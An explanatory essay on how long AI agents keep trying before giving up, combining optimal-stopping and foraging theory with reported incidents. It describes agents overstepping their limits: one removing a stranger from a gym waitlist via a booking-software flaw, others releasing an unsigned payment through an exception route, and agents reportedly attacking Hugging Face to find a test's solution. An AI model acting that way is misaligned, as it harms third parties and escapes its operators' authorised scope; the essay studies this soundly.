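# Persistence in AI agents and the economics of giving up

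## What persistence and giving up mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. Its persistence is how long it keeps trying as failures accumulate, and it gives up when it stops before succeeding. People tend to stop when another try would take more time, money or patience than it seems worth. An agent's next try may cost only a few cents. If that low price keeps agents going where people would stop, they may find things people miss, but they may also cross limits people would respect.

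On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, reported a small case of an agent crossing such a limit. Andrew Bird had asked his AI assistant to book a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the assistant found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it could move him to the top. The assistant removed the stranger in first place, which moved Bird to third. When Bird told it to undo the change, it could not, because the booking software let it remove other people but not add them back. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) noted that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April.

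Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Bird's question. The Next Web puts it before, as part of the agent's own testing, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) put it after. If it came after, Bird had set something close to an *impossible task*, one that an agent cannot complete in the way the person setting it intended. The security researcher Florian Roth made roughly this point when he said the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue.

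An *avenue* is one line of approach to a goal. Bird's agent had at least three: the ordinary booking page, the waitlist, and requests sent straight to the booking software, which did not enforce all of the gym's rules. An *attempt* is one try on an avenue, such as a booking request. The *yield* of an avenue is the expected value of one more attempt on it, before subtracting the time and other resources it takes. Waiting in fourth place on the waitlist, for example, had a low yield.

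The agent consisted of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model and an open-source *harness* called OpenClaw. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, sets its limits and can restart or end its run. It often sets a *token budget*, a limit on how much text the model may read and write on a task, counted in word fragments called tokens.

*Cost per attempt* covers the computing and human attention that one more attempt uses, and the risk of being caught. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an assistant built on the same harness and model. All the attempts failed. The assistant used $500 of tokens, or about eight cents an attempt, and Google suspended an account because of the flood of incoming email. The eight cents exclude the suspension and the time of the participants, who averaged three attempts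 each. If agents had written the emails, most of the human time would have been saved, but the account would still have been suspended. Token bills also leave out *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same time or resources.

The security firm Aikido built a synthetic booking system with the same two weaknesses as the gym's and ran OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 through ten conversations. TechRepublic reported that the agent got round the booking limit in nine of them, five times after only the first user message, and cancelled another user's booking in two. Aikido used one version of the harness, left the model's extended reasoning off, and expects that more reasoning would bring more refusals. Still, the five runs that took only one message suggest that an agent can leave its *authorised scope*, the systems and actions it has permission to use for a task, before it has had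 much chance to persist.

### Exact definitions

Persistence can be counted in attempts, tokens or hours. For attempts, let h(k) be the probability that an agent gives up after its k-th failure in a row. If nothing it tries ever succeeds, the probability that it makes attempt n + 1 is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

and its expected number of attempts is one plus the sum of these products over all n from 1 upwards. When h is constant the total is simply 1/h. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of giving up after each failure makes ten attempts on average; at one in a hundred it makes a hundred. The assumption that nothing succeeds matters, because otherwise a skilled agent would look impatient merely by finishing early.

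An agent that treats each failure as evidence against an avenue should have an h that rises with k. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, estimated something close to the slope of h against k. They gave agents two-step factual questions, a budget of eight actions and a search tool that the experimenters could make fail. In an exploratory analysis of three small open models, each further result that the model had judged useless lowered its chance of stopping the search and answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so the slope was about flat and, if anything, negative.

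*Giving up* means stopping work on an approach or task before succeeding, whether by switching, asking for help or reporting failure. A *give-up policy* is a rule for when to give up, which the agent may learn or the harness may impose. One natural policy is to give up when the expected return is below a set level, called the *stopping threshold*. A bare token budget is a much cruder policy because it ends the run at the same point however promising the next attempt looks.

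An agent can give up on one approach without giving up on the task. Bird's agent went beyond the gym's normal booking route and kept working for its user. Zhang and colleagues documented the opposite failure, in which an agent fails at its task by sticking with an approach that isn't working. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged five results in a row useless. When the experimenters forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. When they let it continue, it answered only one and kept searching on the rest until it ran out of actions.

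An agent's operator, the person or organisation it works for, usually has a project larger than any one task. If an agent working through a queue of payments finds one blocked, it can report that payment and move on to the next, which gives up the task but not the project. If it declined the whole queue because of that one payment, it would give up the project too, including the payments it could have completed.

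### What persistence is not

Persistence differs from capability. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold capability fixed in *Push Your Agent*. Their agents had to collect between 10 and 100 distinct items from software repositories, with an external checker counting the valid ones, and each item was fairly easy to find. Agents often succeeded when the target was 10 items but failed when it was 50 or 100. In one set-up, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 completed 30.6% of tasks unaided and 69.4% when a controller tracked what it had already submitted, steered it to fresh material and blocked early exits. Cai and colleagues use "goal persistence" to mean continuing until a count is complete. This differs slightly from continuing through failure, since an agent can stop at item 40 without having failed at anything. But their result shows that skill at each step is a poor predictor of whether an agent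 keeps going to the end.

Persistence is also different from the length of task that a model can complete. The Next Web put that length at about 12 hours of human work by 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. The figure describes tasks that end in success. A model could finish a 12-hour task with hardly any failures to persist through, or spend a week on an impossible task that looks like five minutes' work.

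Agents can persist badly by retrying blindly. In the item-collecting tasks, gpt-5.4 had a duplicate rate of 66% when it ran in a different harness without a controller. The duplicates used up budget without adding to the count. Blocking early exits did not fix this. In a second set of tasks, made up of small edits and checks, agents that could not quit early completed none, while a controller that also tracked the backlog raised success to 25–50%. Agents that keep trying do not always do so blindly, however. In the search experiment, every model whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept querying it.

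Resisting shutdown is also different from persistence, which describes what an agent does when nobody has told it to stop. A very persistent agent could halt at the first instruction, and one that gives up easily could still, in principle, interfere with an attempt to switch it off. Measuring how many failures an agent will work through therefore doesn't directly show whether it will obey an order to stop.

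"Persistence" also has unrelated technical uses. In computer security, it means keeping access to a system after breaching it, which is what *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates six further senses, none of which requires an agent to keep trying after a failure. They include memory that lasts between encounters, work that can pause and resume, and credentials that outlive the original interaction.

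### Two hard cases

An agent that switches methods every minute but never drops its goal has, on the definition above, low persistence on avenues and high persistence on the task. A single number would not show this difference. Axios reported such a pattern in August 2026, when Claude made what the outlet called a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas.

Whether an agent has persisted on an avenue or given up on it depends on what counts as the same avenue. If every rephrased search counts as a new avenue, no agent ever persists on one. A workable rule is that two attempts share an avenue if the failure of one lowers the expected success of the other. Under this rule, repeated queries to a broken search tool are one avenue, and a second, working tool is another. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents that choice. Two of the models switched at the first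 useless result, while Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action.

An agent that keeps switching approaches deserves more suspicion than one that stays with a failed approach, because each switch is another chance to choose something forbidden. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Among the violations they examined in detail, the most common pattern was that the agent found the normal route blocked and switched to an exception route meant for other circumstances.

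The other hard case is an agent that stops each time but is restarted by its harness. Lee and colleagues included this in their experiment's persistent condition, where the instructions told the agent to see the task through and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped short. One model, Gemma 4 12B, was asked to pay out a research grant that had only one of the two signatures it needed. The model tried to supply the missing signature itself and failed, then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second restart, it released the money through the exception route.

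The model in that run gave up twice, but the run as a whole persisted. Both facts belong in the record because the first is about the model and the second is about whoever configured the harness. A person can also fill the harness's role. The overseer of Claude's mathematical work told it to "keep going" and described his own involvement as mostly encouragement.

Restarts also had less effect than they appear to. Across 12 open models, the persistent condition raised violations of rules written in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6% of runs, but half of the tasks that switched to violation did so before any restart, under the opening instructions alone. Restarts without an instruction to continue made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons. When the user had stated the rule directly, Gemma 4 12B withheld the same payment through all six restarts.

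### Three links that can each fail

The concern about cheap attempts rests on a chain of three claims.

Cheaper attempts lead agents to pursue low-yield avenues for longer only if the agents, or the people who run them, respond to cost. Zhang and colleagues told their agents that each call cost 0.05 against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The small open models still answered at the deadline, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. When the experimenters doubled a stated budget, the small models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, with no gain in accuracy. The tasks were short and the price was notional, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a week-long search. They suggest that lower prices may prolong searches mainly through operators, who grant larger budgets when tokens are cheap, and that agents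 then use the budget they get.

The claim that longer pursuit leads to more coverage and to more breaches of authorised scope has mixed support. *Coverage* is the share of a system's *attack surface* (all the points at which someone could attack it) that a search has examined, or the share of its weaknesses that the search has found. More attempts raise coverage only if they differ from one another, which a 66% duplicate rate makes doubtful. Breaches can also happen without long effort, as the gym re-creation and the 32.2% of rule violations in Lee and colleagues' ordinary runs both show. Some incidents do fit the claim. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks. It also describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face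 in July 2026 in search of a test's solution.

*A rule for giving up can control this.* *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that giving agents an explicit option to quit made them safer with little loss of helpfulness. The effect may depend heavily on whether the agent or the harness applies the rule. When Zhang and colleagues told agents in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row, the agents followed the rule partly or not at all. When the harness enforced the same rule, every model's stopping point depended on the evidence and did not change when the budget doubled. But the rule covered only one approach, and after giving that up, the agents could only answer. An agent with a shell, a network connection and an unfinished task has other approaches to try, and a rule that makes it abandon a hopeless one may lead it sooner to one outside its scope.

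## When one more attempt is worth its cost: optimal stopping

Optimal stopping, a branch of probability theory, provides a standard for deciding when to give up. In the simplest case, each attempt has a probability p of success and a cost c, and success has a value V. The expected benefit of an attempt is pV, so the attempt is worth making if pV is greater than c.

If p, V and c never change, a searcher should either never start or continue until it succeeds. A failure leaves all three as they were, so if the first attempt was worth making, the thousandth is too. Success takes 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of c/p, so the whole search is worth V − c/p on average. With a prize of $10,000, a 0.02 chance of success and a cost of $100 per attempt, the searcher can expect to make 50 attempts, spend $5,000 and come out $5,000 ahead.

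Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used c/p to compare language models, dividing a model's average cost per answer by its chance of answering correctly. They found that the lowest cost of a correct answer to hard mathematics problems roughly halved every few months up to February 2025. When a model has no chance of answering correctly, c/p is infinite, but it can take many failed attempts to tell an impossible problem from a run of bad luck.

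A real search can be very close to the break-even point between never starting and never stopping. In 2025 Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*, each contract cost about $1.22 to examine, and the search found two new vulnerabilities worth $3,694 in simulated profit. That makes p about one in 1,400 and V about $1,850, so the search yielded about $1.30 per contract, eight cents more than it cost, or a profit of $109 per find. Gizmodo reported that token costs for such agents had dropped 70% in half a year, and another such drop would raise the profit to about $1,330 per find. But two finds are too few to estimate p precisely, and if the true success rate were just 10% lower, the search would lose money on average at the original cost.

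Stopping partway through a search makes sense only if something changes during the search. One possibility is that less and less remains to be found. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of a proofreader who pays for each reading and for each misprint that gets through. Suppose a text has 20 misprints on average, each reading catches about half of those remaining, and a reading costs as much as one missed misprint. The first four readings catch an expected 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 misprints, but the fifth would catch only about 0.6, so it isn't worth making. If readings become ten times cheaper, the proofreader should make only three more. Under the chapter's assumptions, the proofreader can fix the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints caught so far gives no information about how many are left.

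A searcher may also stop because it has more to lose. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes the example of a burglar who forfeits the whole haul if caught. If each burglary carries a 1% risk of capture, the burglar should retire once the haul reaches 99 times the average take from a burglary.

### Learning from failure

Failures can also be evidence that an avenue will never work. Suppose an avenue is workable with probability q. If it is workable, each attempt succeeds with chance p. If it isn't, every attempt fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the avenue is workable after n failures is

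q(n) = q(1 − p)ⁿ / [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q].

This is easier to follow in odds. The odds that the avenue is workable start at q/(1 − q), and each failure multiplies them by 1 − p. The next attempt has a yield of q(n)pV, so the searcher should stop when q(n) falls to c/(pV), which means odds of c/(pV − c). Solving for n gives the stopping point:

n* = ln[(q/(1 − q)) × (pV − c)/c] / (−ln(1 − p)).

The searcher makes n* attempts, rounded up, unless it succeeds first. If n* is zero or negative, the searcher never starts. The formula therefore covers both whether to begin a search and whether to continue it, two questions that MacQueen and Miller (1960) treated together in *Optimal Persistence Policies*. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, derived the same stopping point for a worker on a project that may not be feasible.

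The rule of comparing stopping now with making just one more attempt is optimal here because failures can only lower q(n). If the next attempt isn't worth its cost, every later attempt would cost the same and have a lower yield, so no longer plan could make up the loss. If it is worth its cost, making it and then stopping is better than stopping now. In 1961, Chow and Robbins called problems of this kind monotone.

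Looking only one step ahead can fail when early attempts bring benefits only later. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which someone pays for observations to estimate an unknown average. Someone who looks only one or two observations ahead would stop at once, but would do better to plan on making one observation and then, if it is encouraging, forty more. An agent that has to read a large program before it can test anything is in a similar position.

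Suppose q = 0.1, p = 0.02 and V = $10,000. The avenue has a one-in-ten chance of being workable, and if it is, each attempt has a one-in-fifty chance of succeeding.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts before giving up | Most the searcher can spend | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| $10 | 37 | $370 | 5.3% |
| $1 | 154 | $154 | 9.6% |
| $0.10 | 268 | $26.80 | just under 10% |

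At $100 per attempt, the searcher never starts, because the first attempt has a yield of only $20. Once attempts are cheap enough to begin, each further tenfold cut in cost adds about 114 attempts, so persistence grows with the logarithm of the cost reduction. A hundredfold cut, from $10 to ten cents, makes the searcher only about seven times as persistent and lowers the most it can lose from $370 to $26.80. The last 114 attempts in the table raise the chance of success by less than half a percentage point.

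The threshold for starting falls much faster. A searcher starts if qpV is more than c, so the lowest acceptable q falls in direct proportion to the cost: from 50% at $100 to 5% at $10, 0.5% at $1 and 0.05% at ten cents. If an avenue has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being workable, the searcher makes no attempts at a dollar each and 35 at ten cents each. If a system has many such avenues, the largest effect of cheap attempts may be that agents try ones that people never started on.

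Halac and colleagues found that the best stopping time can rise or fall with ability. In the example, where each attempt costs $10, the searcher should make 30 attempts if p is 0.015, 39 if it is 0.03, 14 if it is 0.2 and 6 if it is 0.5. A skilled searcher gets more from each attempt but also learns more from each failure. If an agent that usually succeeds within five attempts has failed 20 times, that is strong evidence that the approach won't work.

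The idea of using the evidence to decide when to stop goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's wartime work, which industry used for quality control. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for examining cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides how much risk of each wrong choice to accept. For a searcher, one wrong choice is to abandon a workable avenue. In the example, a workable avenue has a 47% chance of being abandoned if each attempt costs $10, 4.5% at $1 and 0.4% at ten cents. These risks follow from the cost of an attempt, whereas Wald's investigator sets them directly.

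### Choosing among avenues

A searcher with several options also has to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem that he called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She pays to open each box and may open as many as she likes, but she can keep only the best prize.

Weitzman gave each box a reservation value. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box, with that prize as a fallback. She should open boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop when the best prize she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so she doesn't have to compare all the possible orders.

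For a box that holds either V or nothing, the calculation is short. If the certain prize is z, opening the box gains V − z with probability p. Pandora is indifferent when c = p(V − z), so

z = V − c/p.

This is also the value of searching until success when the odds are known. Weitzman explained that a box's reservation value equals what Pandora could expect to make from an endless supply of identical boxes.

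The rule can put long shots first. Weitzman described a company choosing between two research projects, of which it would use only one. The alpha project costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega project costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. If the company could research only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 after allowing for interest, compared with 19.7 for omega. But if it can research both in turn, it should start with omega, because success would end the search and it could still try alpha after a failure. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. An agent with a larger token budget may therefore be right to start with a different approach, as well as to search for longer.

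Differences in yield matter much less when attempts are cheap. Suppose two avenues each offer a $10,000 prize, with success chances of 0.02 and 0.005. At $100 an attempt, Weitzman's formula gives $5,000 for the better avenue and −$10,000 for the worse one. (The formula assumes that an attempt has a positive expected profit. The worse avenue doesn't at $100, so only the minus sign matters, and Pandora leaves that box closed.) At $1 an attempt, the formula gives $9,950 and $9,800. The better avenue still comes first, but trying the worse one first costs only 1.5 cents on average, because it lowers the chance of saving the $1 for a second attempt from 2% to 0.5%.

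A searcher who cares this little about yield has little reason to judge avenues carefully before trying them. The size of the prize matters more. Suppose a third avenue offers $12,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. It isn't worth trying at $100 an attempt. At $1, its reservation value is $11,000, and the searcher should try it first.

A risk that remains when attempts get cheaper can restore the difference between the avenues' reservation values. Weitzman noted that his discount factor could reflect the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which wipes out all rewards and ends the search. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of such an accident, the reservation values at $1 per attempt fall to about $6,600 for the avenue with the 0.02 success chance and $3,200 for the one with 0.005. Yield matters again because each attempt carries a substantial expected loss.

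Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything in it, but an agent can make hundreds of attempts on one avenue and learn a little from each. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the best search order under many kinds of learning. *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost* (2023) describes the close link between reservation values and the Gittins index, which ranks options when each try changes what the searcher knows. In the learning model above, the reservation value after n failures is V − c/(p × q(n)), so it falls with each failure. The searcher should switch when it drops below the value of another avenue.

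Lowering the cost of each attempt prolongs work on a task without delaying the first switch between avenues. Suppose a searcher seeking a $10,000 prize has two avenues, with a 10% and a 5% chance of being workable, and each attempt on a workable avenue succeeds with probability p = 0.02. The searcher should start on the more promising avenue and leave it after 37 failures, when the probability that it is workable has fallen to 5%. This holds whether an attempt costs $10, $1 or ten cents, because the cost is the same on both avenues and so doesn't affect which is better. At $10 the searcher then gives up altogether. At $1 it alternates between the avenues and gives up after 271 attempts in total, and at ten cents after 499. The marginal value theorem, from the study of foraging animals, covers cases where moving also takes time.

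### When attempts are not independent or the odds are wrong

The calculations assume that, on a workable avenue, each attempt has a fresh chance of success. But agents often repeat themselves, as gpt-5.4 did in the item-collecting tasks, where 66% of its submissions were duplicates. At that rate, if an attempt costs $1, each new thing tried costs $2.94. The searcher in the worked example should then try 100 new things, which would take about 294 attempts. If it counted every duplicate as a new failure, it would stop after 154 attempts, having tried only 52 different things. It would have given up too early, even though a person watching the run would see it keep going for a long time.

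Parallel agents raise a similar problem. *Contests for Experimentation*, by Halac, Kartik and Liu, models several people working on a project of unknown quality, whose shared estimate of its chances falls as the group's total effort grows. By the same logic, ten agents that share every failure should stop after 268 ten-cent attempts in total. If each works alone and learns nothing from the others, they could make 2,680 attempts at an approach that cannot work, even though each follows the right rule for a single searcher.

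The prior probability q may also be wrong. If the searcher in the example believes that q is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, it makes about 109 extra attempts, whatever each attempt costs. Those attempts would waste $1,090 at $10 each but only $10.90 at ten cents each. A searcher that is certain an avenue is workable never gives up on it, even if the task is impossible, because no number of failures can change its mind.

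The most fragile assumption is that the searcher knows p for a workable avenue. If an avenue could have any chance of success, however small, failures are weaker evidence for giving up. Suppose the searcher starts with an estimate of one success in 500 attempts, the same average as in the worked example, and gives that estimate the weight of 500 past attempts. After n failures, it estimates the chance of success as 1/(500 + n), so it should stop when V/(500 + n) falls to c. If each attempt costs $100, it still never starts, but it makes up to 500 attempts at $10 each, 9,500 at $1 and 99,500 at ten cents.

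In this version, persistence grows roughly in proportion to the cost reduction instead of with its logarithm. This is because a few hundred failures almost rule out success if p must be either 0.02 or zero, but they are only weak evidence against a p of one in 50,000, and even that chance is worth paying for at ten cents an attempt. The logarithm is therefore a fair guide when an avenue either has a known success rate or can't work at all, such as a familiar test that may or may not apply to a system. Cheap attempts could justify far more persistence in an open-ended search where only the difficulty of success is unknown.

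### Costs that fall on other people

The formula includes only the searcher's own costs unless someone adds the rest. Suppose each ten-cent attempt also takes $5 of someone's time, perhaps to check a result or deal with an unwanted message. If the agent's operator pays for that time, an attempt costs $5.10 and the searcher in the worked example should stop after 72 attempts. If a stranger bears the cost, the operator still pays only ten cents per attempt and does best to stop after 268. The extra 196 attempts benefit the operator, but their total cost, including the stranger's time, is more than they are worth.

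Cheaper computing widens this gap. When each attempt costs the operator $10 and a stranger $5, the operator would stop after 37 attempts, 21 more than the 16 that would be best for the two combined. If each attempt costs the operator only ten cents, the operator makes 196 too many. The higher price limited the harm to the stranger, although nobody had set it for that purpose.

If each attempt did $20 of harm to other people, the search would not be worth starting once their losses were counted. The operator would still gain about $970 on average from ten-cent attempts, but everyone else would lose about $4,900. In the email challenge that Willison described, the assistant's owner paid for the tokens used in other people's attempts to trick it. No bill included the harm to the stranger who lost first place on the gym waitlist.

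The payoff from another attempt can also be someone else's loss. A thief who takes $1,850 from a smart contract leaves its owner $1,850 poorer, so the theft creates no value to offset the cost of the search, however low that cost gets. A defender who runs the same search can prevent the loss. Anthropic tested its agents in simulation, and the study called for defenders to adopt AI proactively (quoted in Schneier on Security, *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, 2025).

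Economists have more often worried about people giving up too soon. In Halac and colleagues' model, a worker bears the cost of each attempt but does not benefit directly from success. If the employer knows the worker's ability, it can in effect sell the project to the worker, who then receives the full value of success and stops at the efficient time. If the employer can observe neither ability nor effort, the best contracts typically make less able workers stop too early.

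An AI agent may face the opposite incentive. If its training rewards success and deducts nothing for attempts, then c is zero, and the agent has no reason to stop while it sees any chance of success. An operator who charged the agent for tokens would correct part of this, but the agent would still persist too long unless the charge also covered harm to people who are not paying for the search.

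## When to leave for something better: foraging theory

Pandora could move from one box to the next without losing time, but most searchers can't. A security tester who drops one part of a program has to read the next part before testing it, just as a bird that has picked over one bush has to fly to another. Biologists call a clump of food a *patch*, and they have studied how long an animal should stay in one when the food is running out and the next patch is some distance away.

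In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the standard answer, the *marginal value theorem*. A forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate for the whole habitat, counting travel time. If it leaves much earlier, it spends too much of its time travelling, and if it stays much longer, it gains less than it would by moving to a fresh patch.

*Information Farming* (2026) recounts how Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card adapted foraging theory to people looking for information, who also have to decide how long to stay with one source. For an AI agent, a patch is an avenue, and travel is the work of switching to another, such as reading unfamiliar code or setting up new tools. The rate of gain is the avenue's yield per hour, not per attempt.

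### How long to stay

Let F(t) be the total gain from spending time t in a patch, and let T be the time it takes to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, each visit takes T + t and the forager's average rate of gain is F(t)/(T + t). Staying longer raises this average as long as the current rate, F′(t), is above it, in the same way that a student's average goes up with every above-average mark. The average therefore peaks when the two are equal:

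F′(t) = F(t)/(T + t).

Biologists often use the gain function F(t) = A(1 − e^(−kt)), where A is everything the patch holds and k sets how quickly the gains run out. It also describes a search for software flaws, if a component has A of them and each undiscovered flaw is equally likely to turn up in the next hour. The rate of gain starts at Ak and falls to Ake^(−kt). Putting this into the equation gives

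Ake^(−kt) = A(1 − e^(−kt))/(T + t),

which simplifies to

e^(kt) = 1 + kt + kT.

The table gives the solutions for three travel times, with all times in units of 1/k.

| Travel time (kT) | Time in patch (kt) | Share of patch taken | Rate of gain on leaving, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 34% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.61 | 93% | 7% |

A hundredfold increase in travel time makes the best stay about six times as long. The amount each patch holds doesn't affect the best stay, because A cancels out. If every patch held twice as much, the gains from staying and leaving would both double.

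Animals match the direction of the theorem's predictions better than the exact numbers. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reported that he and a colleague had reviewed 125 studies of this model and a related one about choosing prey, and found only 11 clear numerical fits, although most of the studies weren't designed to look for one. But the prediction that longer travel leads to longer stays had held with only two exceptions that Stephens knew of.

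Animals also tend to stay too long. In *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024) had eight mice run between two ports that dispensed sugar water more and more slowly. The mice stayed longer when the ports were four metres apart than when they were one metre apart, as the theorem predicts. They overstayed most when the supply fell quickly, and in the best-fitting model they underestimated how fast it was falling.

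Artificial foragers can also stay too long. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent that had learned a model of its simulated surroundings left close to the times the theorem predicts, but still too late. Agents that learn purely by trial and error may have more trouble because, as *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) points out, they would have to try leaving at many stages of depletion to find the best one. These agents collected rewards in simple simulations, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of how a language model would act when given a shell and a task.

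### When everything gets cheaper together

Suppose an agent both works and switches s times as fast as a person. Then k becomes sk and T becomes T/s, but

(sk) × (T/s) = kT.

Since kt depends only on kT, kt doesn't change either. The agent leaves after 1/s of the time, having made the same number of attempts and taken the same share of the patch.

For example, suppose a person needs ten hours to get to know a new software component, and 1/k is also ten hours. The person should leave after about 11.5 hours of testing, having found 68% of the flaws. An agent that does everything a hundred times as fast should also leave after finding 68%, which takes it about seven minutes. It gives up far sooner by the clock, but after the same number of attempts as the person.

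This result doesn't depend on the exponential curve. Charnov and Geoffrey Parker suggested it in 1995 from an approximation, and Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues proved in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (2013) that it holds exactly for any suitable gain function as long as all patches are alike.

The same is true of prices if the searcher is short of money instead of time. Let w be the price of an attempt, S the price of switching and F(n) the gain from n attempts. A searcher with a fixed budget should maximise the gain per dollar, F(n)/(S + wn), and so should leave when

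F′(n) × (S/w + n) = F(n).

The best number of attempts per avenue, n, depends on S and w only through their ratio, so it stays the same if both prices fall tenfold. With S = $10, w = $1 and k = 0.1 per attempt, the searcher should make about 11 attempts on each avenue, and $1,000 is enough for about 47 avenues. At a tenth of those prices, the searcher should use the saving to try more avenues, about 466, and still make about 11 attempts on each.

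An hourly price matters even less if time is the searcher's limiting resource. If an agent costs c for every hour it runs, whether it is working or switching, its net rate of gain is F(t)/(T + t) − c. Since c is the same for every t, it affects whether the agent is worth running but not when it should leave.

This result differs from that of the Bayesian stopping model, in which cheaper attempts made a searcher more persistent, because the searcher has a different alternative to trying again. In the Bayesian model, a searcher with one avenue could only try again or do nothing, and cheaper computing doesn't make doing nothing any better. Here the searcher can move to a fresh patch, which becomes more worthwhile as computing gets cheaper.

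So speed alone doesn't give an agent a reason to keep working longer than a person would. It has a reason if working has sped up more than switching. In the example, if testing becomes ten times as fast but getting to know a component still takes ten hours, kT rises from 1 to 10 and the agent should find 93% of the flaws before leaving. If only getting to know a component becomes ten times as fast, kT falls to 0.1 and the agent should leave after finding just 34%. An agent that can read a new program in minutes but has to wait for slow tests may therefore be right to give up sooner than a person would.

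The agent also has a reason to stay longer if the alternatives get worse. If R is the average rate elsewhere, the forager leaves when Ake^(−kt) = R, or

kt = ln(Ak/R).

Each time R halves, the stay gets longer by about 0.69/k. *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* gives the example of a picker at a tree with ten apples, who should leave sooner if the average tree has 20 apples than if it has five. An agent with only one plausible approach left is like a picker with no other trees nearby.

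Real avenues are rarely all alike. Calcagno and colleagues showed that in a mixed habitat, the result generally holds only if every type of patch worth visiting speeds up equally. If only one rare type becomes twice as fast to work, R hardly changes, and the forager should do about 0.69 more units of work there. If its stay was 1.15 before, it now does 1.84 units of work in 0.92 units of time, so it leaves earlier despite doing more work. Calcagno and colleagues also proved that improving one type of patch always shortens the best stay in every other type worth visiting. If agents become much better at one kind of search, they should therefore give up sooner on the rest.

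### Many copies at once

An animal can be in only one place at a time, but an operator can run copies of an agent on every approach at once. If there is enough computing power for all of them, keeping a copy on its current approach has no opportunity cost, so the operator only has to compare what the copy gains with what it costs to run.

If running a copy costs c per hour, the profit from a patch is F(t) − ct, before the cost of starting. This is greatest when F′(t) = c, so the copy should stop when

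kt = ln(Ak/c).

Suppose the gains start at $100 an hour and computing costs $1 an hour. Then the copy stops when kt is ln 100, about 4.6, having taken 99% of the patch. A single forager with kT = 1 would have left after a quarter of that time with 68%. The cost of switching no longer affects when a copy stops, because the operator has already paid to start it and the copy has no other patch to move to.

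The price of computing now does affect persistence. If it falls tenfold, each copy should work for another 2.3/k and take 99.9% of its patch. The extra time grows with the logarithm of the price reduction, as in the Bayesian model, because in both cases the only alternative to continuing is to stop. Cheap attempts therefore lead to long persistence when an operator has more computing than good uses for it, but they have much less effect when there is a queue of equally good avenues.

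In practice, operators can't run unlimited copies. Suppose the operator in the example has only enough computing power to work every patch for 2/k. Each copy should then stop after taking 86% of its patch, when it is still gaining $13.50 an hour. Computing accounts for $1 of that. The other $12.50 is opportunity cost, since an extra hour on one patch means an hour less on another.

Rate limits have a similar effect. If a website accepts ten requests a second in total, a thousand copies testing it have to share those ten, and each request used on one avenue leaves fewer for the others. As far as requests go, the copies are a single forager. More computing power would let them think longer between requests but not make more of them.

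The scarcest resource may be human attention. If copies of an agent report possible flaws faster than people can check them, another hour of searching mainly lengthens the queue, and a new report is useful only if it is better than the one it displaces. The right time to leave an avenue then depends on how good its reports are, per hour of review, compared with the others in the queue.

### Which finds to ignore

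A forager also has to decide whether to bother with each thing it comes across. Stephens sets out the standard model of this choice, the *prey-choice* or diet model. Each type of prey has a value e, a handling time h and a rate λ at which the forager meets it while searching. If the forager takes only one type, then for every hour of searching it gains λe and spends λh hours on handling, so its rate of gain is

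R = λe/(1 + λh).

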